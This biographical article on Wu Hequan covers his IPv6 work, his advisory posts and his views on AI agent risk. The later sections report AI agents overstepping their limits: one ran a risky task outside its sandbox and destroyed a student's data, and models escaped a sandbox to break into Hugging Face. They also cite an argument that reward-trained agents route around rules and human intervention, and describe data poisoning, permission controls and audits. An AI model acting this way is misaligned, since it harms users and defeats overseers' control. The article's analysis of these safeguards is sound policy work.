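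Wu concluded that reformers should start in one area, and he proposed 5G. Mobile networks carried about 11% of internet traffic in 2018, according to a Cisco estimate he cited, so a mistake there would do limited damage. He pointed to segment routing, in which the first router on a path writes the route into the packet and later routers follow it, and to "slicing", which divides one physical network into several virtual ones with different speeds and delays. He warned operators that they might lose by these changes, because cheap general-purpose hardware could make them dependent on computing companies instead of telecoms suppliers.

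The argument is persuasive about wholesale redesign but is harder to reconcile with IPv6. Wu says the Internet Protocol won because it did something that existing networks did badly. IPv6 required everyone to change and gave most users nothing they would notice. Slashdot's *IPv6 May Already Be Irrelevant* quotes an essay in which Huston makes this point, describing IPv6 as "just IP, with larger addresses".

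### The objection to deployment by order

If users gain so little, companies may comply with a government order by switching IPv6 on only where inspectors look, so it gets little use. APNIC wrote in 2026 that the global internet is not a "command economy", and that operators with large investments in IPv4 have sensibly tried to earn a return on them. New entrants often choose IPv6 because it is cheaper for them. About 60% of Indian users had IPv6 by the end of 2018, and APNIC singles out the mobile operator Reliance Jio, which built its network on IPv6 for commercial reasons.

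The committee's own figures partly support the objection. By June 2026, more than 98% of Chinese home gateways had IPv6 switched on, yet two-thirds of fixed-network traffic still used IPv4. However, China had left IPv6 adoption largely to its companies for 14 years after CNGI began, and almost nothing had happened. Although an order may be a poor substitute for demand, it got Chinese operators to act when demand had not.

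Wu does not seem to have answered the objection directly, though he accepts its premise. He has written that with NAT so widespread, a larger supply of addresses is no longer enough to drive the change. His case now rests on new functions, which his committee, 推进IPv6规模部署专家委员会, promotes as "IPv6+". Its *“IPv6+”技术创新愿景与展望* calls IPv6 the only upgrade of the internet ready for large-scale commercial use. The longer address leaves room for instructions to routers, so an operator can, for example, steer a bank's traffic along a chosen path. At the committee's conference in October 2025, Wu also argued that IPv6 suits AI agents better than IPv4 does and that agents will in turn help run and protect IPv6 networks, according to 中国新闻网's *“第四届中国IPv6创新发展大会”在北京召开* (2025).

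These functions give operators a reason to use IPv6 inside their own networks, although operators can already steer traffic in similar ways with older label-switching technology. The functions are much less useful to website owners and households, who account for most of the remaining IPv4 use. AI companies have not yet used IPv6 as much as Wu's argument would suggest. In its 2026 report, the expert committee found that IPv6 carried less than 20% of the traffic of some leading Chinese AI applications, including DeepSeek.

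## Advisory roles and views on AI risk

Wu was a network engineer who had advised on the internet for two decades before he turned to artificial intelligence. His posts outside the next-generation internet programme gave him an audience among officials and companies but little power to make rules.

### Internet bodies

Wu was a vice-director of the Advisory Committee for State Informatization at some point between 2002 and 2010. The exact dates are unclear, and this range is inferred from a World Economic Forum entry that lists the post in a profile from his CAE vice presidency. It is also unclear how much he contributed to the committee's advice.

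In 2013 Wu became head of the Internet Society of China, an industry association that more than 70 network operators, manufacturers and research institutes set up in 2001. It now has more than 1,200 members. It runs the annual China Internet Conference, makes policy recommendations, takes complaints about spam and illegal content, and writes codes of conduct for companies to sign. It describes itself as non-governmental and cannot make law, but it is close to the government. Wu's successor, Shang Bing, had been a vice minister of industry and information technology and chairman of the operator China Mobile.

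Wu left the presidency between July 2019 and September 2020. *Quotable quotes from 2019 China Internet Conference* (Wang, 2019) identifies him as president at the opening ceremony, where he forecast that 5G would enter large-scale commercial use in 2020. According to China IGF, Shang was president by 8 September 2020, when he moderated the seminar at which the foreign minister, Wang Yi, proposed a global initiative on data security. Wu attended the seminar for the CAE.

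### The World Internet Conference

Wu's longest-running public role is at the World Internet Conference, which holds a summit each year in Wuzhen. He had attended 11 summits in a row and chaired the jury for its science and technology awards for nine consecutive years when China Daily profiled him as a winner of the organisation's 2024 Distinguished Contribution Award, which also went to 14 companies. The conference had already honoured him in November 2023 as a special contributor to the summit's first ten years. Both honours partly reward his service to the conference, which spans most of its history.

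He chaired the jury again in November 2025. It chose 17 winners from more than 420 entries from 34 countries and regions (China Daily, 2025). Several winners were AI systems, including two large models, Alibaba's Qwen and Tsinghua University's GLM, and a Microsoft agent that writes computer code. Alibaba and another winner, Zhejiang Lab, are among the conference's six founding organisations, and the conference's chair heads China's internet regulator. A prize from this jury brings a technology publicity and some official approval, but it is not a safety assessment.

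### AI committees

Wu was not a founding member of the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee, which the Ministry of Science and Technology announced in November 2017 to advise the government on AI plans and projects. Murphy's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee* lists all 27 members, of whom 17 were academicians. Three have surnames written as Wu in English (Wu Cheng, Wu Zhiqiang and Wu Manqing), so it is easy to mistake Wu Hequan for a founding member.

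Economic Daily's *筑牢智能体发展安全防线* (2026) identifies Wu as honorary chair of the Internet Security Conference, an annual industry event chaired by Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360.

### Large models and agents

Wu set out his concerns about AI in an interview with China Economic Times, a Beijing newspaper. China Daily published excerpts in English as *Humans must keep control of artificial intelligence* (2026).

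Wu describes large models as language models that use statistics to produce the most probable output. In his view, they do not really perceive or understand the physical world, are prone to hallucinations (false statements that sound plausible), and struggle with practical work in industry.

Wu says AI agents emerged to address these limitations and differ in two abilities. Through "closed-loop iteration", an agent acts, remembers what worked and avoids repeating mistakes. Through "toolchain integration", it uses outside databases, software and other models. Wu calls agents partners rather than mere tools. He considers them good at repetitive work and coordination, while people remain better at high-level decisions, emotional judgement and new ideas.

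This contrast is too sharp, because most current agents contain a large model. The model reads the task and chooses an action, other software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which chooses the next action. An agent can avoid some hallucinations by looking up facts, but it can also act on hallucinations it fails to catch. Wu accepts part of this when he lists the large model's training among the possible causes of an agent's mistakes.

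### False information and conflicts between agents

Wu says that AI agents have no effective way to verify what they have learned, so they easily absorb false information and reason badly from it. Errors can persist if they are stored in an agent's memory. For example, a travel-booking agent that stores an outdated refund rule may apply it to every later booking until someone notices.

None of the remedies he proposes in the interview deals with this directly. He wants a record of everything an agent does, including changes to its memory. An engineer could use that record to find out when the false rule entered and remove it, but only after someone had noticed the error.

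Attackers can also plant false information. In *自主性不断增强 AI智能体如何守住安全边界*, 李 (2026) reports that Wei Tao, chief technology security officer of the payments company Ant Group, considers agents clever but naive and easy to mislead. Wei warned that attackers could get in through an agent's knowledge bases, databases and tools. To guard against this, developers would have to check information before an agent stores or acts on it.

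Wu also expects that agents working together will make conflicting decisions and compete for resources. He proposes common communication protocols and interface standards, like those telecommunications engineers developed for networks. With a shared protocol, two agents could discover that they both need the same factory machine at noon, but they would still need a rule about which goes first. If the agents work for different companies, the companies would have to agree on that rule.

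### Overstepping and liability

Wu also warns that autonomous agents may exceed their authority and act without human approval. He would set limits in advance, giving agents full permission for simple information queries and strictly controlling operations that involve money or private data. An agent would start with simple, low-risk tasks and get wider authority as people came to trust it. Users could also require it to propose a plan and leave the final decision to them.

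Such limits are much stronger when something other than the agent enforces them. 李 recounts a case described by Xu Ke, a professor at Tsinghua University. One of Xu's students told an agent to reproduce a software flaw inside a sandbox, an isolated environment for risky work. The agent tried it on the student's work computer instead, and all the data there was lost. The agent evidently had access to that computer, so the instruction alone did not keep it in the sandbox.

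Wu attributes overstepping to autonomy but does not explain in the excerpts why an agent would ignore a limit. Fang Binxing, a CAE academician at Guangzhou University, offers an explanation in Guangming Online's *如何给智能体划边界？院士谈人工智能衍生安全风险* (2026). Developers train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards results. Fang argues that if the goal carries more weight than the constraints, an agent will treat rules and human intervention as obstacles and look for ways around them, even without consciousness or malice.

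Fang would let agents plan, improve themselves, and use resources and tools, but would not let them rewrite their final goals, approve their own upgrades, keep expanding their resources or widen their own permissions. The ban on widening permissions fills a gap in Wu's scheme, since a permission system is of little use if the agent can edit it. The agent incidents that companies have disclosed since July 2026 support Wu's warning about overstepping and show that technical barriers can fail too. They include the OpenAI case described in Qiushi's *智能体时代，如何保障安全* (2026), in which models escaped a sandbox and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

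Gradual authorisation is sensible, but good behaviour on easy tasks is weak evidence of good behaviour on hard ones, where an agent has more ways to go wrong and perhaps more to gain by breaking a rule. An agent given permissions in March may also have a different memory or underlying model by June, so its operator would have to test it again after each important change and be willing to withdraw permissions.

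A person can properly review one large payment, but someone who has to approve hundreds of small steps a day will probably start clicking "yes" without reading. Wu's division of tasks by risk helps by saving human attention for the decisions that matter, but it depends on judging the risk correctly. Even a simple query can leak private data if the agent puts that data into a search.

Wu expects liability to be very hard to determine when something goes wrong. The cause might lie in the model's training, the tools, the agent's memory or an ambiguous human instruction. His proposed record would cover decisions, tool use and memory updates, so investigators could trace many failures. It would help least with faults in training, because training happens before the record begins. A model's written explanation of a choice may also differ from what produced the choice.

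Even a perfect record would not settle who should pay. Yu Rui, a researcher at an institute of the Ministry of Public Security, told the conference that an agent cannot bear legal responsibility, so the people, organisations and platforms behind it must. Yu wants each agent to have a digital identity that others can check and trace. Courts and lawmakers would still have to divide the blame between, for example, the developer of a model and the company that connected it to a bank account.

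### Hacking and privacy

Wu warns that an attacker who takes over an agent may gain access to every app, database and tool it can use. Agents also have access to a lot of data about their users' behaviour, so careless handling of that data can expose users' private lives. He proposes legal limits on agents' permissions and better procedures for obtaining users' consent.

Narrow permissions would limit the damage a hacker could do, though they would not keep the hacker out. A hijacked agent that can only read a calendar is much less dangerous than one that can also send money. Consent is a weaker protection because an agent may select data halfway through a task, so a user who agrees at the start cannot know everything it will open. Asking again each time would be safer but would reduce the convenience that Wu praises.

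### Who would carry out the remedies

Wu calls for regulation and technical measures but does not say which bodies should carry them out. About two months after his interview, the internet regulator, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry jointly issued China's first official policy document specifically on AI agents. According to 环球网's *经济热点快评|为何要给“会干活的AI”立规矩?*, the document made safety and reliability a minimum requirement for the industry and called for product rules, risk prevention and industry self-discipline. These aims overlap with Wu's, but this does not show that he influenced the document.

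Companies would have to do most of the technical work. In November 2026, 20 organisations, including Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, launched a self-discipline pact on AI agents at the Wuzhen summit. Science and Technology Daily's *热点回应丨智能体安全互联有了自律公约* (2026) lists among its commitments risk assessment, monitoring, emergency cut-offs and common standards for finding and connecting agents. The pact resembles the codes of conduct that the Internet Society of China has long promoted and shares their weakness, which is that a voluntary pledge does least to restrain the companies that would gain most from breaking it.

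Tencent already uses some of these controls, according to Zhu Dianjun, a vice president at the company. He told the newspaper that Tencent gives agents defined identities and permissions, logs their access to data and tools, and automatically blocks high-risk operations. The company's own account suggests that Wu's proposals are feasible, but not that they work against a determined attacker or a very capable agent.

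Wu's proposals are widely shared. In July 2026 Wei Kai, who heads CAICT's AI institute, named identity checks, permission control, behaviour audits, anomaly monitoring and real-time response as important supports for deploying agents, according to 经济参考报's *AI迈入智能体时代 安全能力建设提速* (2026). In the same article, Du Yuejin of Zhejiang University argued that regulators cannot look only at the model, because a fault in data, tools, permissions or business procedures can set off a chain of failures. Wu's contribution has been to explain such precautions to a general audience in plain terms.

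### Wu's later statements

In 2018, according to China Daily's profile, Wu called for decentralised security in several layers for industrial networks and thought blockchain, a record shared among many computers, could make industrial systems more reliable. By October 2025 he was speaking about AI agents in connection with IPv6, and in 2026 he turned to how agents behave.

At an industrial internet conference on 30 June 2026, Wu was optimistic about AI agents in factories. In *中国工程院院士邬贺铨：2026年产业正式迈入智能体工业互联网新阶段*, 程 (2026) reports that he predicted agents would connect machines and production lines into systems able to learn, adapt and improve themselves. He also named three obstacles: too little computing power in the controllers beside the machines, no common standard for agents from different manufacturers, and a conflict between industrial control and the randomness of AI.

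The conflict arises because a factory controller has to respond predictably. If a pressure sensor passes a set limit, the controller must always open a valve within a fixed time. A large model usually picks its output from a range of probable ones, so the same input can produce different answers. Wu called for isolating industrial control systems for safety and introducing groups of agents step by step. For example, an agent could suggest a new production speed, which a conventional controller could reject. This safeguard is more precise than those in his March interview because it does not depend on the agent behaving well.

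In the July account in Economic Daily, Wu said AI agents could plan and carry out cyberattacks, share information, strike through many entry points at once and learn from each attempt. He argued that defenders who respond only after an attack would always be too slow, so he wanted "active immunity", meaning security systems that can perceive, predict and adapt on their own. He also urged security companies to sell continuous services instead of separate products such as firewalls, with reviews during development, live monitoring, and new risk assessments whenever an agent changes.

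The advice on services benefits the security companies that attend the conference, though that does not make it wrong. Regular reassessment addresses the problem of agents that change after earning trust. Active immunity is harder to reconcile with Wu's advice that people should make the final decisions, since a defence that must act within seconds cannot wait for a person to approve a plan. As a compromise, his system of graded permissions might let a defensive agent disconnect a suspicious computer by itself, which staff can easily reverse, but require approval before it deletes data or shuts down a power station.

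By November 2026 Wu saw cooperation between agents as necessary. He told Science and Technology Daily that a single agent has limited abilities and may have to call on tools, models and other agents throughout a task, whereas a traditional internet session makes one connection. Because agents learn and change, he proposed checks before they operate, audits while they work, and tracing and evidence-gathering afterwards. He also wanted security testing and a shared platform to monitor threats.

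The live audit is the biggest advance on his March proposals, which stressed tracing responsibility after a failure. If monitors can stop an agent as well as watch it, they may catch a mistake before it spreads to other agents. The system will take time to build. Ao Li, a vice president of CAICT, told the newspaper that links between agents on different companies' platforms were still in technical trials.

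### Gong Ke and Zeng Yi

Gong Ke, executive director of a national research institute on AI strategy at Nankai University, stresses the risks of holding back AI more than Wu does. In 财新网's *对话龚克：AI发展必须与安全统一，不发展才是最大的不安全* (2026), he argues that failing to develop AI would be the greatest danger. He thinks society should not wait for absolute safety before proceeding, and favours flexible regulation, ethical rules built into engineering, and monitoring throughout a system's life.

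Wu and Gong are close in practice. Wu also wants to deploy agents, and gradual authorisation is a way to do so without first proving them safe. But when the evidence is poor, Wu's rule is to keep the agent's permissions narrow by default. Gong's slogan doesn't set a default, because a country can develop AI quickly in medicine, for example, while holding it back from power grids.

Zeng Yi, a professor at Renmin University who chairs the World Internet Conference's AI committee, argues that developers can make a model highly safe with no real loss in its ability to solve problems. In Guangming Online's *乌镇声音｜曾毅：“安全这件事，鱼与熊掌可以兼得”* (2026), he cites research, including his own team's, to support this. He wants governments to offer safety as a public service by warning companies of hazards, and he wants countries to notify one another of serious incidents.

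Zeng and Wu can both be right, because Zeng's finding concerns the model and most of Wu's remedies concern what an agent may do once it is in use. A safe model may solve problems as well as an unsafe one, but an agent that has to wait for permission will still finish some jobs later. Zeng also looks further ahead than Wu did in the March interview, which dealt with agents already in use. On a panel with the US senator Bernie Sanders, quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, Zeng said there was no practical way to keep superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, safe enough to rule out catastrophe. Permissions and audit records would protect much less against such a system, which might find flaws in the controls that their designers had missed.
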